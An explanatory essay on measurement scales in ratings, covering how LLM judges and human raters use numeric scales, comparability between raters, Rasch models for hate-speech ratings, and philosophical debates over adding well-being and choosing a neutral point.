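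Jo and colleagues tested whether language models are similarly sensitive. Five models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. The scales varied in how many points they had (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed only whole numbers or any value in the range, and whether they included negative numbers. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

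Changing one feature moved scores by 0.085 to 0.098 on average and moved 18% to 20% of the texts into a different third of the range. Toxicity, the closest of the three to a moral rating, was the least stable. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts moved to a different third, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

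Some of this movement comes from rounding, since a 3-point scale forces a score of 0.3 to become 0 or 0.5. But changing the range still moved scores by 0.068 when the models could give any value. The figures also include any variation the models would show if they scored the same text twice on the same scale.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven LLM judges rate answers from five benchmarks, twice with the normal numbers and once with the numbers reversed. The repeat run let them separate the effect of the reversal from ordinary variation between runs. For the reversed run, they kept the descriptions of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", then converted the scores back for comparison. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict either way.

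On a benchmark of news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time with the normal numbers but matched it 65.2% of the time with the reversed ones, a drop of 24.9 percentage points. The drop was 16.9 points for Gemma-4-31B and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, by more than 2 points in 30 of them, and stayed the same in the other one.

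Reversing the numbers could also change which system ranked first. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of varied tasks with a specific rubric for each, the best system changed for two of the seven judges, while the other five gave the same ranking both ways. For GPT-4o mini, one of the two, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings. Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought individual ratings closer to human ones in 13 of 14 cases. The improvements were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.02 in rank correlation, and may come partly from having two scores instead of one.

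Moral ratings are sometimes less affected by the choice of scale than other ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the scales with a coefficient that equals 1 when the rescaled scores are identical. It averaged 0.96 on MoralChoice, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, and 0.74 on MT-Bench, which contains open-ended questions. This suggests that the choice of range has little effect on ratings of moral dilemmas. It doesn't show that the steps between ratings are equal, since a judge could space its ratings unevenly in the same way on all three scales.

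### Checking an average with ordinal methods

Researchers who report means can check whether their conclusions hold when they use only the order of the ratings. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *RBTACT* for a language model they had trained to write useful comments on research papers. Three experienced reviewers rated comments from nine systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The new model had the highest mean for actionability, 3.46, with GPT-5-chat second at 3.38. It also had the highest median, 4 against 3 for every other system, and the largest share of ratings at 4 or higher, 52% against 47% for GPT-5-chat. Its first place therefore didn't depend on assuming equal steps between ratings, though its lead over GPT-5-chat was not statistically significant.

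Wu and colleagues tested significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they describe as avoiding the assumption of equal intervals. Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* why it doesn't. The test subtracts one rating from the other in each pair, then ranks the differences by size. It therefore counts a change from 1 to 3 as larger than a change from 4 to 5, which the order of the ratings alone can't justify. The sign test counts only how often each system got the higher rating, so it avoids this problem, but it is less likely to detect a real difference.

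The mistake is common. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 61 of 309 comparisons between pairs of groups used the signed-rank test, more than used any other test. They recommend cumulative link models, a family that includes ordered probit. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how a comment's stated source affects people's ability to spot its fallacies, refitted its ratings with such models and reached the same substantive conclusions. Such checks are worth making, but agreement between two analyses of one dataset is weak evidence that they would agree on another.

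### Medians, majority judgment and shares

The median is the most familiar substitute for the mean. With an odd number of ratings, it is the category of the middle rating, which stays the same under any relabelling that preserves the order of the categories. But the median ignores most of the distribution. In the study by Wu and colleagues, eight of the nine systems had the same median for helpfulness, although their means ranged from 4.05 to 4.28 and the share of ratings at 4 or higher ranged from 73% to 83%. The median is also a poor summary of safety ratings, because a chatbot that gets 51 ratings of 4 and 50 ratings of 1 has the same median as one that gets only 4s.

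Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment, a voting method that uses medians but breaks the ties. Voters grade every candidate in words, such as "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If two candidates tie, the method removes one median grade from each, repeatedly, until their medians differ. In the earlier table, A and C both have a median of 4. A has 25 ratings above 4 and 35 below, while C has 30 above and 28 below. As the method removes 4s, A's median changes first, dropping to 3, so C wins. C wins despite having three times as many 1s as A, because a 1 counts no more against it than a 3 does. Voters might welcome this because it limits what anyone can achieve by exaggerating, but it is a drawback for a developer looking for rare, serious failures.

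Another approach, used in rank-sum tests, is to ask how often a random rating of one system beats a random rating of another. This also uses only order, but it may not produce a ranking. Suppose system X always gets a 3, 60% of Y's ratings are 2 and the rest are 5, and 55% of Z's ratings are 4 and the rest are 1. Then X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 67% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time.

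Developers can also report the share of ratings at or above a threshold, such as 4. Relabelling the scale doesn't change the share, but the choice of threshold can decide the result. C beats B by 27 points at "4 or higher" and loses by 5 points at "2 or higher". Reporting the share at every threshold avoids that choice and preserves the whole distribution. Readers can then check for dominance and work out how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse a difference in means. But when each option leads at some thresholds, as here, the shares don't determine a winner, and someone still has to decide how much worse a 1 is than a 2.

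## Comparability: whether the same number means the same from different raters

Even if every rater spaces the numbers evenly, one person's 4 may mean something different from another's. Raters may differ in level, as when one gives a 4 to any decent answer and another gives it only to the best. They may also differ in unit. If one rater uses the whole range from 1 to 10 and another uses only 5 to 7, a one-point difference from the second rater probably marks a bigger gap between answers.

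### Levels and differences

Suppose two raters score two answers from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for better answers.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

A has the higher sum. B wins under maximin, a rule that picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.

Doubling rater 2's numbers gives 6 for A and 10 for B. If each rater has an interval scale and nothing connects the two scales, the new numbers represent the same facts as the old ones. But A's sum is now 13 and B's is 14, so changing one rater's unit has reversed their order.

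If we instead add 5 to rater 2's original numbers, the sums become 15 and 14, so A stays ahead, but the lowest ratings become 7 and 4, so maximin now picks A instead of B. If we change the label 3 to 1 for both raters in the original ratings, maximin still picks B, but the sums become 8 and 9, so B now has the higher sum too. Sums therefore need differences that are comparable between raters, while maximin needs comparable levels.

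Amartya Sen proved this kind of result for well-being, in response to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow raised in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule for combining several people's rankings into one overall ranking. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) lists his conditions. The rule should work for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone ranks A above B, the overall ranking should too. The overall order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's ranking should always determine the overall ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are at least three options. For example, majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Under the Borda count, which pairwise reward-model training follows, how people rank a third option can reverse the overall order of two others.

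Sen thought the problem was that rankings contain too little information. In his framework, each person has a number for each option, and any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts must lead to the same overall ranking. The table applies this framework to ratings. A subscript i marks an amount that may vary between raters.

| What is comparable | Admissible transformations of a rating x | Rules that survive |
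|---|---|---|
| Only each rater's own order | fᵢ(x), a separate increasing function for each rater | One rater decides |
| Each rater's own differences | aᵢx + bᵢ | One rater decides |
| Levels between raters | f(x), the same increasing function for all | Maximin |
| Differences between raters | ax + bᵢ | Sums |
| Levels and differences between raters | ax + b | Maximin and sums |

In the first two rows, a second rater counts only when the first rates two options equally. The example shows why. Rater 1 prefers A, rater 2 prefers B, and we can make either rater's gap as large as we like by choosing the units. A rule that looks only at the ratings of these two answers therefore can't use the sizes of the gaps. It can use only the raters' rankings, so Arrow's problem returns. Nebel (2021) notes in *Utils and Shmutils* that this happens even if each person has an interval scale. Proving that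 every annotator's ratings had equal steps would therefore not justify adding one annotator's ratings to another's.

Full comparability isn't always necessary, though. If rater 1 rates A 3 points above B and rater 2 rates B 2 points above A, A has the higher sum as long as one of rater 2's points is worth less than 1.5 of rater 1's. Sen called this partial comparability. A developer who can rule out a difference in units that large can trust the sum.

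The example also depends on both raters having scored both answers, so that Rater 2's extra 5 points raised both sums equally and cancelled. If one group had rated A and another had rated B, the offsets would not have cancelled, and comparing the totals would have required comparable levels as well as comparable differences.

### Changing the unit or changing the facts

If rater 2's numbers double, rater 2 may have switched to points half the size, in which case the overall ranking should stay the same. Or rater 2 may have come to care twice as much about the choice, which could be a good reason to change the ranking. A rule that receives only numbers can't treat these cases differently. Sen described the same problem in 1977: his conditions could not distinguish an increase in everyone's well-being from a reduction in the unit used to measure it.

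Nebel argues that this confusion has led theorists to reject reasonable moral views. If everyone's well-being lies on one ratio scale, multiplying all the numbers by the same amount is an admissible transformation, so the standard framework requires moral rankings to stay the same when this is done. That rules out, for example, the view that people below a sufficient level of well-being, set at 50, have priority, and that otherwise only the total matters. Suppose Ann and Bob could have 45 each, or Ann could have 60 and Bob 30. The totals are equal, but on this view the first outcome is better because it gives more to Bob, who is below 50 in both. If we double the numbers, Ann and Bob have 90 each in the first outcome, and Ann has 120 and Bob 60 in the second. Nobody is below 50 now, so the ranking changes and the two outcomes are equally good.

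It also rules out prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, if some lives can have negative well-being. Suppose four people are at zero, and a gain of 1 for one of them exactly makes up for a loss of 0.8 for another. Then, with the numbers doubled, a gain of 2 must exactly make up for a loss of 1.6. Prioritarians think it is better to spread the gain and the loss over more people, so giving two people 1 each and taking 0.8 from each of the other two must be better than doing nothing. But this is the original trade made twice, and each trade is neutral, so it must also be exactly as good as doing nothing.

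Nebel solves this by applying moral rules to amounts of well-being instead of bare numbers. Let a util be an arbitrary unit of well-being, as a kilogram is an arbitrary unit of mass. The threshold in the example is then 50 utils. If we switch to half-utils, Ann and Bob's 45 becomes 90, but the threshold becomes 100, so they remain below it and the ranking stays the same. If Ann and Bob instead become twice as well off, they rise to 90 utils while the threshold stays at 50, so the ranking changes. Prioritarians can do the same with a constant that determines how quickly priority declines with each additional util, so neither view needs a uniquely correct unit.

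Nebel compares this with trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann cuts down one tree after one year and another after two, at 2 and 4 metres, for an average of 3. Bob cuts down both of his after 1.75 years, at 3.36 metres. In months, these times are 12, 24 and 21, and putting those numbers into 2ᵗ makes Ann's trees taller on average. This doesn't show that the year is the only correct unit of time, because the correct formula is 2^(t/1 year). In months the divisor is 12, so Bob's trees are still taller on average.

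The drawback of this approach is that moral theories need constants, such as a threshold of 50 utils, that may have no further explanation. Nebel accepts that a theory without them is simpler, but replies that physicists accept the gravitational constant because their best theory needs it. *Ethics without numbers* also concedes that the earlier paper assumed that people's well-being can be added and divided. The later framework applies moral rules directly to levels of well-being, without assuming that those levels have any numerical structure.

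The objection is a convincing defence of those moral views, but it doesn't make anyone's ratings comparable. A developer can't apply a rule about amounts without knowing the amounts, and a spreadsheet of ratings doesn't provide them. The objection does suggest a better way to write a safety threshold. "No answer worse than one that causes a broken arm" specifies a level of harm that people can translate into any scale, whereas the meaning of "no answer below 3" depends on who the raters are.

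### Giving every rater the same benchmark

Psychologists often have one group of people rate one act and a separate group rate another. Random assignment balances strict and lenient raters across the groups, but it can't remove a shift in the scale that the act causes, as when people judge a prank against other pranks but a war crime against other atrocities. That shift explains the absurd results in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse*, by Vladimir Chituc, Molly Crockett and Brian Scholl. Collecting more ratings would make both averages more precise without making them comparable.

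A similar problem affects comparisons between groups of people. Stanford University's profile of Chituc describes four experiments with Scholl on the claim that women feel anger more intensely than men. Women did report more anger on labelled scales. But if they felt all anger more intensely, the anger they had in mind for the label "extremely angry" would be more intense too, and the two effects would cancel. Chituc and Scholl call overlooking this the El Greco fallacy, after the painter of elongated figures. If astigmatism had made the world look stretched to El Greco, his canvas would have looked stretched too, and his figures would have come out normal. The difference disappeared when participants used a general labelled magnitude scale, which asks people to judge intensity against sensations of every kind. This counts against the original finding, but comparing men and women on the new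 scale depends on the assumption that the strongest sensations they can imagine are equally strong.

The stated benchmark that removed the absurd result about the prank gives all raters the same act to compare with. But raters may still differ in how bad they consider that act and in what they mean by "three times as bad".

The choice of benchmark may matter too. *Reluctance to Downplay* found that people distinguish less between two wrongs when they start from the worse one, so using murder as the benchmark might produce smaller gaps than using theft. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can fully reverse from one task to another, which suggests that people sometimes form them on the spot. Changing the rating method may therefore change the judgment as well as how people report it.

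We have an independent reason to trust the benchmark in the prank case, because hardly anyone thinks that humiliating someone is worse than a war crime involving murder. The question of moral luck has no such obvious answer. The same change of method reversed the conclusion of a study on moral luck, which is good evidence that the conclusion depended on the method but weaker evidence that the new conclusion is right.

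### Eight countries and a one-dollar theft

A shared benchmark can also make groups that agree appear to differ. Sellin and Wolfgang used magnitude estimation for their index of delinquency and divided each crime's average rating by the average rating for stealing one dollar. If that theft averaged 17 and a fifty-dollar theft averaged 34, the fifty-dollar theft scored 2. In 1970, the criminologist André Normandeau compiled such scores from eight countries. An assault causing death scored 117 in the Belgian Congo, 51 in England, 26 in the United States and 8 in Taiwan, and Normandeau treated the differences between countries as real.

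Pease, Ireson and Thorpe showed in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries* (1975) what was wrong with an example of two countries that use numbers in the same way.

| | Theft of $1 | Theft of $50 | Assault causing death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating in country A | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Average rating in country B | 20 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Score in country A | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Score in country B | 1 | 2 | 50 |

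The countries disagree only about the one-dollar theft. Dividing by its rating hides that disagreement and makes country A seem to take the other two crimes twice as seriously as country B does. One could just as well divide by the assault rating. The fifty-dollar theft would then score 0.04 in both countries, and the one-dollar theft would score 0.01 in A and 0.02 in B. This gives the right answer here only because the countries agree about the assault.

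The benchmark crime, stealing a dollar, may also seem more serious where a dollar buys more, which would lower the scores of all crimes that don't involve money. Raters imagine the usual offender and circumstances for each crime, and these probably differ from country to country too.

Pease and colleagues proposed standardised scores instead. They subtracted each country's median score from its other scores, then divided by the average distance from the median.

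| Country | Death: Normandeau's score | Death: standardised | Rape: Normandeau's score | Rape: standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 117 | 12.78 | 7 | 0.48 |
| England | 51 | 9.34 | 15 | 2.30 |
| United States | 26 | 7.91 | 11 | 2.81 |
| Indonesia | 9 | 5.25 | 6 | 3.00 |

Standardising the scores reverses the order of England, the United States and Indonesia on rape. On Normandeau's scores, raters in England seem to take rape most seriously and raters in Indonesia least. On the standardised scores, rape stands out most from other crimes in Indonesia and least in England.

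The standardised scores measure only how serious people consider a crime relative to other crimes in the same country, because standardising gives every country the same median and spread of seriousness. If people in England considered every crime worse than people in Indonesia did, the scores could not show it, as Pease and colleagues acknowledged. They thought ranking the crimes within each country might be the least misleading option. Whitfill and Slocum's adjustment of their annotators' money amounts relies on a similar assumption, so it reduces the influence of anyone who really sees larger differences than other people do.

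### The many-facet Rasch model

If several raters judge the same things, their answers can provide some evidence about how their scales are related. The many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates the differences between raters along with the quantity they are rating. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech. Their raters answered several questions about each comment by choosing from ordered categories, with higher categories for more hateful comments. The model is

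ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses category k, such as "strongly agree", rather than the category just below it, such as "agree". The terms on the right are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ, the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide, so a question about genocide has a higher δ than one about disrespect.
- α, the rater's reluctance to choose hateful categories, which the literature calls severity.
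- τₖ, the threshold for category k. The model estimates each threshold separately, so the steps between categories need not be equal.

Suppose θ is 2, δ and α are each 0.5, and τₖ is 0. The log-odds are then 1, so the rater is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher category as the lower one. A rater with an α of 1.5 would be equally likely to choose either.

If the same rater answers the same question about two comments, δ, α and τₖ cancel:

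(θ₁ − δ − α − τₖ) − (θ₂ − δ − α − τₖ) = θ₁ − θ₂.

The log-odds must therefore differ by the same amount for every rater and every question. In Sen's framework, α corresponds to bᵢ, a separate offset for each rater, but the model has no equivalent of aᵢ, a separate unit for each rater. It corrects for differences in level between raters but assumes unit comparability. If one rater's log-odds rose twice as fast with hatefulness as everyone else's, the model would fit that rater badly. Many statisticians would then add a multiplier for that rater, but followers of Rasch keep the model and take the bad fit as evidence of a problem with the rater, the questions or the concept.

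The correction matters most when raters judge different things, because a system that happens to get strict judges would otherwise look worse than it is. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* combines the Rasch model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for choices, and includes terms for several biases of LLM judges. On MT-Bench, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.80, meaning they ordered about one in ten pairs of language models differently. One of the biases was favouritism towards models from the judge's own developer. A single offset for the judge can't correct this favouritism, because it affects only some of the models. According to the paper, removing known biases doesn't establish that the corrected score measures the intended quality.

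### Nine language models rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment and respectfulness to whether it dehumanises people or calls for violence or genocide. Nine LLMs answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. The researchers then estimated one scale from the LLMs' answers and compared it with the scale from the human answers.

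The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The spacing of the questions was similar at the mild end, which covers disrespect and insults, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide at the severe end were much further apart on the LLMs' scale. A rank correlation can't detect this difference. Someone who used the LLMs only to find the most hateful comments might never notice it, but it would matter to anyone who compared the sizes of gaps.

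Each answer category should have a higher threshold than the one below it, but for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the LLMs' thresholds were in no consistent order. When two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the category between them is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is. Yet the LLMs agreed well with one another on most questions. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

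Raters can agree closely even when thresholds are disordered. If all nine LLMs used only the lowest and highest of five categories, and always agreed which applied, alpha would be 1 even though the three middle categories had no function. People's thresholds were also out of order on the genocide question, so the collection's creators had merged its five answers into two.

To compare the LLMs directly with human raters, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human answers. All nine LLMs chose hateful categories more readily than the median human. If the LLMs had differed from people only in this way, subtracting an offset for each LLM would have made the ratings comparable.

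But the differences also depended on the question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of question and LLM, the ratings differed significantly from what the LLM's overall reluctance predicted. All nine LLMs labeled comments as hate speech more readily than expected, but they were generally more reluctant than expected on the three most severe questions. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read those three questions more literally than people do but apply the general label of hate speech more broadly.

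The LLMs also differed from human raters depending on whom a comment targeted, significantly so in 82 of 126 combinations of LLM and targeted group. All nine LLMs were more willing to choose hateful categories when a comment targeted Muslims, and they were generally less willing when it targeted gay people. The human raters may have biases of their own, so these differences don't show that the LLMs were wrong. But a single correction per LLM is not enough, because the differences vary with the target.

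Even the order of the questions changed some LLMs' levels. When the researchers put the question about genocide first and the one about sentiment last, four of the nine LLMs became significantly more reluctant to choose hateful categories. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a higher category over the one below it fell by a factor of 1.84. An offset estimated with one version of a prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

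A good fit would have been evidence for a common scale, because the model requires the gaps in log-odds between comments to match across raters and questions. The ratings could easily have contradicted this, and in part they did. The collection was designed to construct an interval variable in this way.

However, that variable is measured in log-odds, not badness. As with the ordered-probit model, we could stretch the scale unevenly without changing the predicted ratings, so the fit doesn't show whether equal steps in θ are equal steps in badness.

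The fit also does not establish that two raters have the same attitudes. One rater may consider a call for genocide ten times as bad as an insult, and another a thousand times as bad. If both choose the same categories for every comment, the model gives them the same α and fits both perfectly.

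## Sums: what adding up harms or well-being would require

On an interval scale, a comparison of totals can depend on where the zero is. If a rater gives two minor harms a 2 each and one serious harm a 3, the minor harms have the higher total, 4 to 3. Subtracting 2 from every rating reverses the order, because the minor harms then total 0 and the serious harm is 1.

This reversal can't happen when every option contains the same number of ratings. Suppose a hospital must choose between two policies that affect the same three patients.

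| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Policy Y | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If we subtract 2 from every rating, the totals become 3 and 4, so X still does less harm. Subtracting a different amount for each patient wouldn't change the order either, because each patient counts once in each total.

### Adding gains and losses

Moving from Y to X reduces the harm to patients 1 and 2 by one point each and increases the harm to patient 3 by one point, a net reduction of one point. These changes are differences, so they don't depend on where the zero is. The hospital needs a point to be the same amount of harm for every patient, but it doesn't need to know how badly off anyone is in absolute terms. The same is true of many choices in which every option involves the same people, such as how to divide a fixed supply of a drug.

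The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that we can sum people's well-being if we can compare one person's gains and losses with another's. With a fixed population, ranking options by their totals gives the same result on every admissible scale, so he took the totals to represent the sum of people's well-being. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel replies that a ranking can stay the same on every admissible scale without representing the quantity its name suggests. For example, ranking people by the logarithm of their height gives the same order in any unit, but that order represents height. Broome's ranking represents the sum of people's gains and losses between two options. If we can compare only gains and losses, we can't say which of two people is better off, so we have no common levels to add.

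Nebel's reply seems right, though it doesn't change what the hospital should do. The distinction matters when the options contain different numbers of people or harms. To know whether an extra person raises or lowers total well-being, we have to know whether that person's well-being is positive or negative. Multiplying the average by the number of people doesn't help, because the result still depends on where the zero is.

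### Choosing a zero

Charity evaluators face this problem when they compare saving lives with improving them. Many use the WELLBY, which is a rise of one point on a 0-to-10 well-being scale for one person for one year. To value extra years of life, they choose a neutral point, at which being alive is neither good nor bad, and count only the well-being above it.

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of someone who would live another 30 years with a well-being of 7 out of 10. With a neutral point of 5, saving this person is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 2, it is worth 150. A programme that raises the well-being of 100 people by one point for a year is worth 100 WELLBYs either way, so it is better than saving the life if the neutral point is 5 and worse if it is 2.

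Researchers have tried to find the neutral point by asking people, and the estimates that Dupret and Plant collected run from 0.56 to 6.05. Saving the same person would be worth 193 WELLBYs if the neutral point were 0.56, but 28.5 if it were 6.05. Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. In one British pilot survey, the average answer was 5.30 when researchers asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, and 1.26 when they asked when life is no longer worth living. Larger samples would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which one is the neutral point.

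The neutral point is hard to set from theory, too. If it is 5, extending the lives of the many people who report less than 5 counts as bad. If it is 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Dupret and Plant say any number in between is arguably ad hoc. They suggest the neutral point may depend on what well-being is. If well-being is happiness, the natural zero is the point at which someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If it is satisfaction with one's life, people may be entitled to set their own neutral point.

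The same difficulty arises in AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports scores for the "functional wellbeing" of language models, meaning that they behave as if they had well-being, whether or not they are conscious. Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that the researchers showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, asked which had made them "more happy / less sad", and fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers. Intellectual or creative work scored +1.32 and attempted jailbreaks scored −1.63.

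The researchers also publish an index of how often each model avoids clearly negative experiences, which depends on where the zero is. Ten of the 18 kinds of conversation they list score below zero, but only five would if the zero were 0.4 points lower. Choices between pairs can't show where the zero should be because, as with reward models, they determine only the differences between scores.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models try to end bad experiences when they can. This evidence is more relevant, but people also leave good experiences for better ones, so the point at which a model stops may depend on the expected alternative. Williams has the more basic doubt that the answers may reflect preferences or value judgments rather than anything that functions like pleasure or pain. In that case, the zero point wouldn't separate pleasant states from unpleasant ones.

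Philosophers have proposed several definitions of a neutral life. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, shows that three common ones each conflict with some views about well-being:

- **Non-existence.** A life is neutral if it is exactly as good for the person as never existing. Brown doubts that this comparison makes sense, since someone who never exists has no life to compare.
- **Balance.** A life is neutral if it contains equal amounts of good and bad. Suppose we measure the good by units of pleasure and the bad by units of pain, but each unit of pain matters twice as much as a unit of pleasure. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of 12 − 16 = −4, while a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of 1 − 4 = −3. The first life has more pleasure than pain, so it counts as good, but it is worse than the second, which counts as bad. We could avoid this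 by weighing the pain before comparing, but then we need to know what it means for a pain to be "more bad" than a pleasure is good.
- **Emptiness.** A life is neutral if it contains nothing good or bad, like a life spent entirely in a coma. But some people think that a life without any pleasure is bad.

Nebel thinks that calling some level of well-being "zero" would not be enough, even if everyone agreed on a definition. Numbers on the resulting scale would represent only distances from that level, as they do in Celsius. We would still need a reason to think that people at that level have no well-being, and an account of what having no well-being means.

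One could reply that the chosen level matters morally, whether or not it is a true zero. Nebel answers that we could then choose a second level, declare that it matters too, and assign it the value one. That would fix the unit as well as the zero, so no change of scale would be admissible. To avoid this, a defender would have to show that only one level has this special importance, and Nebel is not optimistic that anyone can.

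### Laying rods end to end

Extensive measurement is the standard way to construct a ratio scale, and it sets the zero without anyone choosing it. It requires a set of objects, a way to compare them and a way to combine them, called concatenation. The usual example is a set of rods that we compare by length and concatenate by laying them end to end.

We write a ≽ b if rod a is at least as long as rod b, a ≻ b if it is longer, and a ~ b if they are equally long. We write a ∘ b for the rod made by joining a and b, and na for n copies of a joined together. Joining any two rods in the set must give a rod that is also in the set, and five axioms must hold for all rods a, b, c and d.

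| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c | If a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c. |
| Completeness | a ≽ b or b ≽ a | We can compare any two rods. |
| Weak associativity | a ∘ (b ∘ c) ~ (a ∘ b) ∘ c | It doesn't matter which joint we make first. |
| Independence | a ≽ b if and only if a ∘ c ≽ b ∘ c, and if and only if c ∘ a ≽ c ∘ b | Joining the same rod to both, at either end, never changes which is longer. |
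| Archimedean | If a ≻ b, then na ∘ c ≽ nb ∘ d for some whole number n | Enough copies of a small difference make up for any large one. |

To see how the last axiom works, let a be 11 cm long, b 10 cm, c 1 cm and d 100 cm. Although a is only 1 cm longer than b, 99 copies of a joined to c are as long as 99 copies of b joined to d, since both come to 1,090 cm. If d were infinitely longer than c, no number of copies would be enough to make up the difference.

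The five axioms hold if and only if we can assign a number u to every rod so that

a ≽ b if and only if u(a) ≥ u(b), and

u(a ∘ b) = u(a) + u(b).

The second line gives the plus sign a meaning. The sum of two lengths is the length of the rod made by joining two rods of those lengths end to end.

The result is a ratio scale, so we can change the unit but can't add a constant to every number. If we add k to each, the combined rod gets u(a) + u(b) + k, while the numbers for its parts add up to u(a) + u(b) + 2k. These are equal only if k is 0.

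An object has a value of zero if adding it to another makes no difference. If a ∘ b ~ b, then u(a) + u(b) = u(b), so u(a) = 0. An object's value is positive if adding it to another gives more than the other alone, and negative if it gives less. Every rod has positive length, but a scale of well-being would presumably need positive, negative and zero values.

Harms can violate these axioms. Suppose someone considers breaking their left arm and breaking their left leg equally bad. If their right arm is already broken, breaking the left arm may be much worse than breaking the left leg, because it leaves them without a usable hand. This violates independence. The two left-side breaks would have to get the same number, so adding the number for the broken right arm would give equal totals for two outcomes that aren't equally bad.

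### Combining lives

Nebel looks for a way of combining lives, or things in them, that satisfies the axioms. The combination has to be natural. Otherwise we could define the combination of topaz and gypsum as diamond, because their Mohs numbers add up to diamond's, and claim to have added their hardnesses.

One proposal is to add well-being by joining parts of a life, as we add lengths by joining rods end to end. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes a simple version for episodes of pleasure and pain, which combines two episodes into a longer one that starts with the first and ends with the second. To add up the well-being of two people, we imagine a single life with one part exactly as good as the first person's whole life, followed by another exactly as good as the second person's. Zero is the value of a part that makes a life neither better nor worse.

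Adding up the well-being in a life works if all that matters is how good each moment feels. But many people think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one that goes from happiness to misery, even if the parts are equally good. Independence rules this out because it makes the order of the parts irrelevant. It also rules out the idea that going to space makes an astronaut's earlier years of training more valuable, in addition to being valuable itself.

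The Archimedean axiom also causes trouble, because it implies that for any life, however long and wonderful, a life made of enough barely worthwhile moments would be better. One could give up the axiom and use lists of numbers instead of single numbers, but independence would still have an odd consequence. If no number of barely worthwhile moments can match a wonderful life made of a billion equally good moments, then no number of them can match even one moment of that life. This is because if one of its moments were no better than a thousand barely worthwhile moments, the whole life would be no better than a trillion barely worthwhile moments.

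We could instead combine whole lives, by merging two populations into a larger one that contains all their members. We then have to say in what respect we are comparing populations. If we ask which population is better overall, the axioms require totalism, the view that one population is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of well-being. Egalitarians reject totalism, though many of them also care about the total.

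For instance, an egalitarian may prefer one person at level 10 to three people at level 3, since neither case has any inequality and the first has the higher total. Now add ten people at level 3 to both. The first population has one person at 10 and ten at 3, which totals 40, and the second has thirteen people at 3, which totals 39. The egalitarian may now prefer the second, because everyone in it is equally well off, but independence doesn't allow this reversal.

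Completeness is also doubtful here. Many people think that adding someone to the world is neither good nor bad in itself for a range of levels of well-being. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains why such additions can't leave the world exactly as good as it was. If a world with Cain at level 1 and a world with Cain at level 3 were both exactly as good as a world without him, the two worlds with Cain would be equally good. But the second is better for Cain and no worse for anyone else. Rabinowicz concludes that the worlds with and without Cain are incommensurate, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good.

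Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". If Eve's well-being falls from 4 to 3 and Cain is added at level 3, one change is bad and the other is neutral, so the result should be worse. On Rabinowicz's view, it is only incommensurate with the original world. Rabinowicz tries to defend the view despite this, but if he is right, single numbers can't represent how good populations are.

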